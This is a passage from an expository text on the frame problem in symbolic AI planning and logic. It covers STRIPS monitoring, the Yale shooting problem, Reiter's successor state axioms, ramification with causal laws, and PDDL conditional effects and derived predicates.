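When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the model's prediction. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, a program that carried out the plan and tracked whether the plan was still working. It used a "triangle table" to record which effects of each action the later steps and the goal depended on.

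From this table the program obtains a "kernel" for each point in the plan: the set of facts that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. To compute the kernels, it works backwards from the goal and from each operator's precondition to the point where each fact should first become true. For the plan that gathers three boxes, the kernels are:

| Point in the plan | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
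|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| After going to $c$ | $c$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| After pushing box 2 | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | $d$ |
| After going to $d$ | $d$ | $b$ | $b$ | $d$ |
| End | anywhere | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |

After each action, the monitor tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the last, which is the goal itself. It continues from the first kernel it finds true, so the robot can skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan.

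The monitor therefore checked only the facts that the plan still needed. None of these kernels would include facts about a cup on box 2. If the cup fell and broke during the push but the box still reached $b$, the monitor would find the third kernel true and continue. If pieces of the cup stopped the box short of $b$, the monitor would detect that the box was in the wrong place.

Fikes and Nilsson chose this deliberately. They observed that the actual state would rarely match the predicted one, and that most of the differences wouldn't affect the plan. A robot that stopped to replan at every difference would get little done. But they judged whether a difference mattered by whether the plan could still succeed, so the monitor could detect side effects that prevented the robot from reaching its goal and still miss others.

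### Letting sleeping dogs lie

The assumption also saves computation. Raphael gave an example in which 1,000 facts describe each state, six actions are worth considering at each point, and a typical task takes four actions. The search tree then has about 1,000 states, so storing each in full would mean storing about a million facts. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes reduces this to about 3,000. STRIPS took this approach, keeping all formulas in one shared memory and giving each world model short lists of its additions to and deletions from the initial model. Before each proof, it marked only the current model's formulas as visible.

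It also saves time. In the earlier example of a 20-step plan, STRIPS would need none of the 190 applications of frame axioms, because it never touches the facts that stay the same.

In 1987 Drew McDermott named this the "sleeping dog" strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program modifies the parts of its data that represent what has changed and leaves the rest alone without examining it. In the earlier example of the teacup with a spoon in it, the robot would update the cup's location and the cupboard's contents but not consider the spoon, because its goal doesn't involve the spoon.

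The program saves time by not checking whether a push has changed facts that aren't listed among its effects, which is also why it misses the spoon. To catch such changes, it would have to recheck the facts that the strategy lets it ignore, or have a way to identify in advance which ones to check. If the programmer tells it to look for things standing on a pushed box, the check is quick, but it covers only the kind of side effect that the programmer has thought of.

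### What a STRIPS plan guarantees

In their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed." The deletion rule in the 1970 note could cause errors because it deletes the listed fact and any formula containing a more general version of it. Taken literally, the rule would delete a box's old location along with the general law that an object in one place isn't in another. Fikes and Nilsson avoided this in their example by assuming that the law belongs to every world model.

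Vladimir Lifschitz worked out in 1987 when the method is reliable, and the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a computer-checked proof of his theorem. It depends on whether an operator's description is *sound* for the actual action. The main conditions are that, whenever the precondition holds:

- the action is possible;
- everything on the add list is true afterwards;
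- everything on the delete list is false afterwards, unless it is also on the add list;
- every other basic fact in the model's vocabulary is as true or false as it was before.

If the initial model is correct and every description is sound, the actions can be carried out in order and everything in the final model, including the goal, will be true. The fourth condition is the STRIPS assumption, which here must be true of each action for the guarantee to apply.

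The description of pushing fails this condition when there is a cup on the box. The cup was at $b$ before the push and isn't afterwards, but neither list mentions this change. The theorem then guarantees nothing about a plan that includes this push, not even that the box will reach $c$, although it probably will. If the author removes the cup from the vocabulary and the description is otherwise accurate, the description becomes sound and the guarantee applies in full. But the guarantee covers only facts that can be stated in the vocabulary, so the cup can still fall off the box.

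The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which McDermott and others designed for the first international planning competition in 1998, uses the same rule. The push operator looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action push
  :parameters (?k ?m ?n)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (at ?k ?m))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?m)) (not (at ?k ?m))
               (robot-at ?n) (at ?k ?n)))
```

The negated effects are the delete list and the others are the add list. The action description doesn't list what stays the same, because the language defines an effect so that any fact it doesn't mention is unchanged. The file in the Archive of Formal Proofs includes a lemma that if a fact is in the model and not on the delete list, it is in the next model. Later versions of PDDL also have derived predicates, which planners recompute in each state from the basic facts, much as Fikes and Nilsson made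 "next to" depend on the locations of boxes.

The same file proves that every well-formed PDDL action of this basic kind is sound. But the proof compares each description with an action defined by that description, so the two always match. Whoever writes the description of `push` still has to check in the room that it matches what happens when a real box is pushed.

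## Logical solutions and the assumption they rest on

STRIPS doesn't need frame axioms because it keeps every formula in its database that the action's description doesn't mention. Researchers who wanted a program to reason in logic needed a general premise with the same effect, stating that nothing changes unless something changes it. This default is called the *law of inertia*, and ordinary logic can't express it. The solutions that eventually worked all assume, in some form, that the program's list of causes of change is complete.

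### Why ordinary logic cannot express the law of inertia

Write $\mathit{holds}(f,s)$ for "fluent $f$ is true in situation $s$". The simplest attempt at the law is that every fact survives every action:

$$\mathit{holds}(f,s) \rightarrow \mathit{holds}(f,\mathit{result}(a,s))$$

This contradicts every description of a change. If object A is red and someone paints it blue, A comes out both red and blue, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. So the law needs an exception clause. McCarthy supplied one in the 1980s with a predicate for abnormality:

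$$\mathit{holds}(f,s) \wedge \neg\mathit{ab}(f,a,s) \rightarrow \mathit{holds}(f,\mathit{result}(a,s))$$

Here $\mathit{ab}(f,a,s)$ means that doing $a$ in $s$ stops $f$ from being true. This removes the contradiction, but the program can't use the axiom until it has proved, for example, that moving A is not abnormal with respect to A's colour, which its premises don't imply. Adding the missing statements one at a time would be as much work as writing the frame axioms.

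The program needs a rule that lets it assume "not abnormal" whenever it has no reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't include such a rule because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the program has concluded that A is still blue after its move to the garden, and then learns that A landed in a pot of white paint. The old premises are all still there, so the program still concludes that A is blue. The programmer could write the paint pot into the axiom beforehand, but the list of exceptions is open-ended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The programmer wants the program to draw ordinary conclusions even when some exceptions haven't been thought of yet.

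People often withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of someone who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays. This person expects a meeting next Thursday, without proof that the day will be typical, but drops the expectation on learning that the adviser will be away. Around 1980 several researchers published *non-monotonic* logics, in which a conclusion may no longer follow once a premise is added.

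### Defaults and circumscription

Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) adds rules with a consistency check. One of them, the frame default, was meant to replace all the frame axioms at once:

$$\frac{\mathit{holds}(f,s)\ :\ \mathit{holds}(f,\mathit{result}(a,s))}{\mathit{holds}(f,\mathit{result}(a,s))}$$

The frame default lets a program conclude that a fact $f$ will hold after an action $a$ if $f$ holds now and the program can consistently assume that $f$ will hold after $a$. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates the rule with a room that has Alice in it and Bob outside. Bob enters. An axiom that whoever enters is in the room afterwards implies that Bob is now there, but it doesn't cover Alice. The program uses the frame default to conclude that she is still in the room, and a matching default for false facts to conclude that Carol, who was outside, is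 still outside.

Defaults can conflict. In the standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the defaults are that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. This gives two coherent sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. A cautious program accepts only what belongs to every extension, so it concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott didn't object to this, since the facts don't determine the answer.

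McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, compares models, which are complete ways things could be that make all the premises true. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of its own. The program concludes whatever is true in every minimal model. When someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden, the painting has to be abnormal with respect to A's being red. The premises don't require the move to be abnormal, so A stays blue in the minimal models. If the programmer later adds the paint pot, the move becomes abnormal in every model, and the program no longer concludes that A stays blue. McCarthy hoped that the inertia axiom and circumscription would together replace all the frame axioms.

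### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, tested this on a brief story. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. The example became known as the Yale shooting problem. Their paper won a conference prize, and they later revised it as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

The story starts in situation $S_0$. Loading leads to $S_1$, waiting to $S_2$ and shooting to $S_3$. There are four axioms:

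1. Fred is alive at the start: $\mathit{holds}(\mathit{alive},S_0)$.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded: $\mathit{holds}(\mathit{loaded},\mathit{result}(\mathit{load},s))$.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred, and is abnormal with respect to his being alive: $\mathit{holds}(\mathit{loaded},s) \rightarrow \mathit{ab}(\mathit{alive},\mathit{shoot},s) \wedge \mathit{holds}(\mathit{dead},\mathit{result}(\mathit{shoot},s))$.
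4. Facts persist unless the action is abnormal with respect to them, which is McCarthy's inertia axiom.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But there are two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| $S_1$, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
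| $S_2$, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| $S_3$, after shooting | Fred dead, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| The one abnormality | shooting, with respect to Fred's being alive | waiting, with respect to the gun's being loaded |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because the axioms don't mention that firing empties it. Even the answer that everyone wanted contains a missed side effect.)

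Both models in the table are minimal. If the gun is loaded in $S_2$, the shooting axiom makes the shot abnormal. If it isn't, it was loaded in $S_1$ and became unloaded during the wait, so the inertia axiom makes the wait abnormal. Every model therefore contains at least one of these two abnormalities. Each model in the table contains exactly one, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets wouldn't help choose between them, because each model has one.

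Both models come from assuming that events are normal, but in a different order. Someone who works forward from the beginning assumes that waiting is normal, finds the gun loaded in $S_2$, and has to accept that the shot is abnormal. Someone who works backward from the end assumes that the shot is normal, infers that the gun can't have been loaded, and has to accept that something unloaded it during the wait. Circumscription doesn't take the order of events into account, so it gives no reason to prefer working forward, and we can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead at the end.

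So a program could not prove that loading, waiting and shooting would kill Fred. McCarthy and Hayes's program had failed on the telephone call in the same way, and it had no law of inertia. According to Lifschitz, McCarthy's theory of moving and painting blocks also had unintended minimal models. Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers from default logic and from the non-monotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle. They got them again when they replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time.

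### Ways to get rid of the unwanted model

In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg added to the many existing replies to the shooting problem. Their reply is based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about.

Many of the other replies treated earlier and later times differently. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This selects the intended model, because the shot comes after the wait. Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription gets the same result by minimizing abnormality at one point at a time, with the programmer specifying that earlier points take priority. But preferring late abnormalities is odd as a general rule. If there are two waits and Fred turns out to have survived, the gun must have become unloaded during one of them, and the rule implies that it was the second,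 although nothing in the story favours it. Hanks and McDermott raised a different doubt, pointing out that if years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded.

Another group of repairs appeals to reasons for change. Lormand (1998) explains in *Frame Problem* that the shot gives the program some reason to believe that Fred stopped being alive, but the program has no reason to believe that the gun stopped being loaded. It should therefore give up the assumption that Fred stays alive.

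Logic programming offers a similar solution. According to Lifschitz, researchers noticed in 1987 that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults, because Prolog treats a statement as false when it fails to prove it. Such a program represents the effect of an action as a one-way rule. It can infer from a loaded gun and a shot that Fred is dead, but it can't infer from Fred being alive that the gun is unloaded. The unwanted model depends on that backward inference. Without it, no rule can unload the gun, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies.

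Hanks and McDermott were not impressed by Shoham's and Lifschitz's early repairs. The appeal of circumscription had been that one simple, general addition to logic would minimize abnormality in the right way. Hanks and McDermott argued that if someone first has to work out which model is right and then find a formula that selects it, the preference for that model is the real theory and the formula adds little.

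### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. It builds on *explanation closure*, which Andrew Haas had proposed in 1987 and Schubert developed in 1990. An explanation closure axiom lists everything that can cause a given kind of change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it put the object down or dropped it. A robot that only walked across the room did neither, so it is still holding the object. This one axiom replaces the separate frame axioms for all the actions that have nothing to do with holding.

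Haas and Schubert wrote these axioms by hand. Reiter showed how to derive them from the list of effects. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, work through the fluent "broken", which has three listed effects. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{fragile}(x) \rightarrow \mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(\mathit{drop}(r,x),s))\\
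&\mathit{nextto}(b,x,s) \rightarrow \mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(\mathit{explode}(b),s))\\
&\neg\mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(\mathit{repair}(r,x),s))
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation begins by collecting the conditions under which an arbitrary action $a$ breaks $x$, and those under which it mends $x$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma^+ &= \exists r\,(a=\mathit{drop}(r,x) \wedge \mathit{fragile}(x)) \vee \exists b\,(a=\mathit{explode}(b) \wedge \mathit{nextto}(b,x,s))\\
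\gamma^- &= \exists r\,(a=\mathit{repair}(r,x))
\end{aligned}$$

So far this only rewrites the list. If $\gamma^+$ is true, $x$ is broken afterwards, and if $\gamma^-$ is true, it isn't. The next step adds something new, the assumption that these are the *only* ways for "broken" to change:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\neg\mathit{broken}(x,s) \wedge \mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^+\\
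&\mathit{broken}(x,s) \wedge \neg\mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^-
\end{aligned}$$

Brachman and Levesque call these frame axioms in disguise. Rearranged, the upper one states that if $x$ is unbroken and $\gamma^+$ is false, then $x$ is still unbroken after $a$, whatever action $a$ is. Putting everything together gives the *successor state axiom* for "broken":

$$\mathit{broken}(x,\mathit{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma^+ \vee (\mathit{broken}(x,s) \wedge \neg\gamma^-)$$

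The general form, for any fluent $F$, is

$$F(x,\mathit{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(x,a,s) \vee (F(x,s) \wedge \neg\gamma_F^-(x,a,s)).$$

A fluent holds after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. Deriving this rule also requires that no action can make a fluent true and false at once, and that actions with different names are different actions.

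Suppose a robot drops a fragile vase, repairs it, and then drops a cup. The vase is broken after the first action and unbroken after the second. The third action involves neither an explosion nor dropping the vase, so $\gamma^+$ is false, and the program can prove that the vase is still unbroken.

The household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents needed 940 frame axioms and 60 statements of change. Now 50 successor state axioms replace both, and 20 precondition axioms specify when each action is possible, for a total of 70. The successor state axioms are also short, because 60 changes spread over 50 fluents average little more than one action each. In the domain with 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents, 11,000 axioms replace almost ten million.

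Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, which draws on Reiter's slides, makes the same comparison but leaves out the axioms stating that actions with different names are different. For 20 actions, there are 190 pairs of names to distinguish, plus up to 20 axioms stating that the same action done to different objects counts as different actions. The programmer does not have to write these by hand, because a program can generate them from the list of names.

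This reduces what people have to write much more than what the program has to compute. In the earlier example of a 20-step plan, a program that handles one fact and one action at a time still takes 190 steps. Thielscher therefore credits successor state axioms with solving the representational frame problem but not the inferential one. Schubert showed that explanation closure can help with computation too. It can justify the STRIPS method of leaving unaffected facts unexamined, so a program can use this fast method and still be supported by a proof.

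### An unlisted effect becomes a proved non-effect

Reiter's axiom has the same form as McCarthy's formula for the STRIPS database, but it describes the world rather than the database's contents.

Suppose the household robot pushes a table with the vase on it, and the vase falls off and breaks. The list of actions that change "broken" contains only dropping, exploding and repairing. Pushing a table is none of these, so $\gamma^+$ is false, and the program can give a valid proof of the false conclusion that the vase will be unbroken after the push. The program would certify the plan even if the owner had added "the vase is unbroken" to the goal.

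With only the effect axioms, the program could not have proved that the vase broke or that it stayed intact. With handwritten frame axioms, someone would have had to write down that pushing a table never breaks anything, and might have hesitated over it. Under Reiter's procedure, that claim follows automatically from the absence of an entry, so nobody writes or reads it. Writing the 940 frame axioms was tedious, but it made a person look at each combination of action and fluent.

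Soutchanski openly states the assumption, which he explains as not having missed anything. Lormand is harsher, saying the approach replaces huge numbers of axioms about non-changes with "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, such as the claim that all the possible causes of a certain kind of effect are known.

Circumscription and default logic make much the same assumption, and an example in Schubert's 1990 paper shows how it can lead to unsupported conclusions. A robot drops an object. The only relevant axiom is that a fragile object breaks when dropped, and the program has no information about whether this one is fragile. It should leave the question open. But a method that minimizes change concludes that the object did not break, and from this it infers that the object wasn't fragile.

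*Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) extends the criticism to Reiter. A robot that moves next to a window may also end up next to other things, depending on the exact path it takes. But if the only listed way to be next to an object is to go to that object, Reiter's derivation yields a proof that the robot is not next to the second window along. Schubert illustrates the danger of assuming this by imagining a sniper across the street and blinds drawn on the first window only, so that a robot wrongly assuming it is not next to the second window could be exposed to fire.

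His remedy is to write the two halves as separate axioms. The first states what going to an object definitely achieves. The second, a closure axiom, states that the robot comes to be next to an object only if it went there or to something nearby. If the robot goes to something nearby, the program draws no conclusion about whether it is now next to the object, which is the right response when nobody knows. A person has to write the closure axioms, since no mechanical procedure can find them in the list of effects. They must still cover every cause. A closure axiom for "broken" that omits falling off a pushed table leads to the same false proof about the vase.

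Schubert thinks people can live with this. He argues that effect axioms are just as fallible, and nobody refuses to use them because paint sometimes dries out or a brush is the wrong size. A reasoner needs practical certainty, and it can revise its axioms after a surprise. This is a fair defence where surprises are rare and do little harm, but a weaker one for a planner whose first evidence of a missing cause is a broken vase.

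Neither McCarthy's system nor Reiter's would have predicted that the push would break the vase, but they differ in what happens once the robot's camera shows the pieces on the floor. In McCarthy's system, the program can treat the push as abnormal with respect to the vase and carry on. In Reiter's, which uses classical logic, the program can't withdraw its conclusion. The observation contradicts the axioms, so someone has to add the new cause and derive the axiom again.

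Program verification, the business of proving that software does what it should, has a frame problem where the completeness assumption can actually be checked. Someone who has proved that a piece of code updates one memory cell correctly also needs to know that it left the rest of memory alone. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a *frame rule* for this:

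$$\frac{\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\ C\ \{Q * R\}}$$

The top line means that if $P$ is true beforehand, the code $C$ runs without a memory error, and if it finishes, $Q$ is true afterwards. The star means that $P$ and $R$ describe separate parts of memory. So a proof that $C$ changes one cell from 3 to 4 also shows that a separate cell containing 7 still contains 7, provided $C$ doesn't assign to any variable that $R$ mentions. The rule is safe because the original proof would have failed if $C$ touched a cell outside the part $P$ describes. The programming language's definition specifies what memory each command can touch, but nobody has such a definition for a room with a vase in it. Even the language's definition describes an idealised machine. In some real memory chips, reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in the row beside it.

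### How much of the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", citing Lifschitz's article and a 1997 book by Murray Shanahan. Lifschitz makes the narrower claim that by 2001 the frame default had been "fully exonerated" and used in an important project. Gryz, however, quotes a 1996 survey in which Leora Morgenstern reported a widespread view that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect.

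The favourable verdict is reasonable for the question McCarthy and Hayes asked. If someone knows what each action does, they can now write it down without also listing what it doesn't do, and a program can derive the rest. But Reiter put "sometimes" in his title, and Soutchanski explains that the solution covers actions that happen one at a time, have outcomes that are certain, take no time, and have no indirect effects beyond those that someone has already worked out and listed. Researchers have extended the methods to simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change, with varying success. Neither the original solution nor these extensions establish whether the list of causes is right, or whether the law of inertia is justified, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor disputed.

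Lifschitz had in mind the RCS Advisor, a logic program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in orbit. The program checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of the system had failed. One of its rules is a frame default under which the signal on a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can derive otherwise. The programmers chose this over explanation closure because flipping a switch has one direct effect, on the switch, and many indirect effects that depend on how the rest of the system is connected. With the frame default, they could write down the direct effect and the rules of the device, and leave the program to derive the indirect effects.

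## Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

The RCS Advisor derived indirect effects, which are changes that follow from general laws about the world but aren't in an action's description. The *ramification problem* is how to derive such effects without listing them under every action that might cause them.

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gives an example of a long chain of indirect effects. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position. But the switch may turn off a lamp, someone in the dark may walk into a chair, the chair may fall into a television set, and the imploding television may set off the fire alarm. Thielscher suggests, as a rough guide, that an action's effects include only what happens before anyone could step in. The falling chair, which somebody might catch, would then belong to a later step.

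Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit the name to J. J. Finger, whose thesis dates from the 1980s. Thielscher points out that Finger was studying the logical consequences of a planner's *goals*, a slightly different topic. If the goal is to have the cup on the box and the box at $c$, for example, the cup must end up at $c$ too, so a planner can discard any plan that leaves it elsewhere. Ginsberg and Smith applied the word to the consequences of actions.

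### The box and the cup, with a law added

When STRIPS pushed a box from $b$ to $c$ in the earlier example, its model left the cup on top of the box at $b$. Suppose the programmer now adds two laws:

$$\mathit{on}(x,y) \wedge \mathit{at}(y,l) \rightarrow \mathit{at}(x,l)$$
$$\mathit{at}(x,l) \wedge l \neq l' \rightarrow \neg\mathit{at}(x,l')$$

Whatever stands on a thing shares its place, and nothing is in two places at once. Laws like these, which every possible state must satisfy, are known as *state constraints*. With them, the program can work out where the cup is:

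1. The push puts the box at $c$.
2. The cup is still on the box, so by the upper law it is at $c$.
3. By the lower law it is not at $b$, so the program removes the old location.

The effects listed for "push" do not include the cup's movement. The same laws would apply to towing or lifting the box. They would also apply to a stack, since a saucer on the box gets its location from the box and a cup on the saucer gets its location from the saucer. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, uses nearly the same law for a package in a truck. He compares the task to tracing the effects of changing one pointer in a large C program. Listing the effects on every other pointer is hard, but the principle behind them can be stated in a sentence.

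The program can use the laws to derive the cup's move, which is not listed as an effect, but it still has to do the derivation.

The second step also has a gap. The law of inertia supports the premise that the cup is still on the box, but it equally supports the premise that the cup is still at $b$. From that premise and the same two laws, the program can conclude that the cup is no longer on the box. The laws allow the cup either to have travelled with the box or to have stayed behind.

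### A suitcase with two latches

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints which refer only to whether fluents are true or false are too weak to determine what an action does. The standard illustration is his suitcase, which springs open when both latches are up:

$$\mathit{up}(L_1) \wedge \mathit{up}(L_2) \rightarrow \mathit{open}$$

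The suitcase is closed, with latch 1 down and latch 2 up, and someone lifts latch 1.

| | Before | Direct effect only | Intended outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch 1 | down | up | up | up |
| Latch 2 | up | up | up | down |
| Suitcase | closed | closed | open | closed |

Suppose a suitcase is open whenever both its latches are up. If the suitcase is closed with one latch up, and the program lifts the other latch without changing anything else, the result violates this law. The program can satisfy the law by also opening the suitcase or by dropping the first latch. Each repair changes one further fact, and neither set of changes contains the other, so a rule to change as little as possible doesn't determine which one is right.

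The unwanted outcome gets in because the law is logically equivalent to another one:

$$\mathit{up}(L_1) \wedge \neg\mathit{open} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{up}(L_2)$$

Suppose a suitcase is always open when both its latches are up. Anyone who sees it closed with latch 1 up can infer that latch 2 is down. But the closed suitcase is only evidence about latch 2 and doesn't push it down. Thielscher makes the same point with a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are closed. A program that has only this constraint may predict that closing one switch makes the other jump open, instead of turning on the lamp.

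Whether such an outcome is absurd depends on knowledge that the constraint doesn't contain. *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) describes a living room that gets stuffy if objects cover both of its ventilation ducts. A newspaper is lying on one duct, and a robot puts the television on the other. Under minimal change, either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper flies off its duct. Winslett accepts both outcomes because the description doesn't specify the physics of the ducts. A programmer who knows that the newspaper will stay put can rank the fluents so that, when either change would satisfy the constraint, the program changes the air in the room rather than the location of an object. Ranking the latches above the lid would resolve the suitcase example in the same way.

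Thielscher describes a circuit for which ranking gives a wrong result. When the first switch is up, current can flow through the second switch to a lamp. When it is down, current can flow through the third switch to a relay, which pulls the second switch open. Suppose the first switch is down, the second is closed and the third is open. If someone closes the third, the relay should come on and open the second. But a program that only ranks switches above lamps and relays also allows the first switch to flip up by itself, which keeps the relay off and lights the lamp. Neither rank suits the second switch because it is a cause in one part of the circuit and an effect in another. Thielscher acknowledges that a third rank would fix the problem for this circuit, but a programmer would have to work out most of the indirect effects beforehand to choose the ranks.

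Preferring small changes can also rule out a real side effect. In a variant of the circuit, closing one switch completes the lamp's circuit and powers the relay that then breaks it. The lamp may flash before the relay acts, and a detector may record the flash permanently. Minimal change excludes the recorded flash because the outcome without it involves all the same changes except that one.

### Laws with a direction

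Lin's remedy was a new predicate. $\mathit{Caused}(p,v,s)$ means that something, which the program need not identify, causes fluent $p$ to have truth value $v$ in situation $s$. The suitcase law, which Grünwald quotes in an online discussion of this work, then becomes

$$\mathit{up}(L_1,s) \wedge \mathit{up}(L_2,s) \rightarrow \mathit{Caused}(\mathit{open},\mathit{true},s).$$

Nothing causes latch 2 to drop, so by the law of inertia it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to open. The program can still infer from a closed suitcase that a latch must be down, but it can't treat the closed suitcase as the cause. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, likewise require every change to have a cause, and don't accept a change just because it is minimal.

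Grünwald objected that it isn't clear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. This hardly matters for a suitcase, where everyone agrees what causes what, but it matters more in domains where people disagree, because the predicate provides no test to settle the disagreement.

Lin's 2003 system turns such laws into action descriptions automatically. For each action it writes $\mathit{init}$ for what is true before and $\mathit{succ}$ for what is true afterwards. Applied to lifting latch 1, the procedure gives

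$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{succ}(\mathit{up}_1) &\leftrightarrow \mathit{true}\\
\mathit{succ}(\mathit{up}_2) &\leftrightarrow \mathit{init}(\mathit{up}_2)\\
\mathit{succ}(\mathit{open}) &\leftrightarrow (\mathit{succ}(\mathit{up}_1) \wedge \mathit{succ}(\mathit{up}_2)) \vee \mathit{init}(\mathit{open})
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the upper two lines into the last one leaves

$$\mathit{succ}(\mathit{open}) \leftrightarrow \mathit{init}(\mathit{up}_2) \vee \mathit{init}(\mathit{open}).$$

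After the lift, the suitcase is open if and only if latch 2 was already up or the suitcase was already open. This is a successor state axiom, but the programmer did not have to list opening among the effects of lifting a latch. The system also prints the result in a STRIPS-like format for ordinary planners. The system has to spell out every law for every object, so it needs a finite list of objects in advance.

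Thielscher's method starts from the state that STRIPS would produce and treats it as provisional. The program then applies *causal relationships* of the form "this change causes that change if a condition holds", one after another, until the state satisfies all the constraints. It can generate the relationships itself if the programmer supplies the constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which. The suitcase law involves three fluents, so a change in one might force a change in another in six ways. If the programmer lists only the latches as influencing the lid, the program keeps the two relationships in which raising one latch opens the suitcase if the other is up. It discards the relationship in which raising one latch makes the other drop.

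The program also has to remember which changes have just occurred. For example, two switches might be joined by a spring so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the first should spring open and the second should stay closed. But the provisional state has both switches closed regardless of which was closed last, so the program can't determine from that state alone which one should open.

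Describing indirect effects with causal relationships can take far fewer rules than listing every outcome of an action. Suppose one switch is part of $n$ lamp circuits, each with a second switch of its own. To describe every outcome of flipping the shared switch, a programmer would need $2^{n+1}$ separate action laws but only $4n$ causal relationships. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 action laws or 40 causal relationships, and a single flip uses at most ten of the 40.

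### Conditional effects and derived predicates

Planners mostly rely on two simpler devices. Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from the late 1980s, extended STRIPS with *conditional effects*, which occur only if some condition holds when the action begins. For example, dropping an object breaks it only if it is fragile. PDDL adopted the idea, and with it the push operator can move the cup:

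```
(:action push
  :parameters (?k ?m ?n)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (at ?k ?m))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?m)) (not (at ?k ?m))
               (robot-at ?n) (at ?k ?n)
               (forall (?x)
                 (when (on ?x ?k)
                   (and (not (at ?x ?m)) (at ?x ?n))))))
```

The last three lines move only the things directly on the box, so if the cup is on a saucer, the saucer goes to $c$ and the cup stays at $b$. Whoever writes the domain must also anticipate that things can stand on boxes, and must repeat these lines in every other action that moves an object.

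A *derived predicate* needs only one definition for all actions:

```
(:derived (located ?x ?l)
  (or (at ?x ?l)
      (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (located ?y ?l)))))
```

Here the author enters `at` only for things that stand on the floor, and the planner works out `located` for everything else, however high the stack. When the box moves, the cup's location changes too. Fikes and Nilsson's repair could only remove the old location, whereas this definition also supplies the new one. An action can change a derived fact only by changing the basic facts it is derived from.

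But the planner recomputes derived facts in every state, so a derived fact does not persist once its conditions stop holding. If the author defined `open` as "both latches are up", an open suitcase would shut in the model as soon as one latch slipped down. Lasting damage raises the same problem. A vase stays broken after it falls, so `broken` has to be a basic fact, and the author has to add it to each action that can break a vase, usually as a conditional effect.

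The devices differ in how much a person has to foresee. An author who uses conditional effects must think of each combination of an action and a circumstance. With derived predicates or causal laws, the author can state a dependence once and let the program work out the combinations, but still has to know that the dependence exists.

### What can stop an action

Laws about effects are written as if the action will work. McCarthy and Hayes gave a rule that looking up a number and dialling it puts the caller in conversation, and they listed seven ways this could fail. The page may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, or the telephone company may have misprinted it. The person being called may have got a telephone only recently or may suddenly be incapacitated, or the telephone system may be out of order. A programmer could add a condition to the rule for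 each of these mishaps, but others would always be possible.

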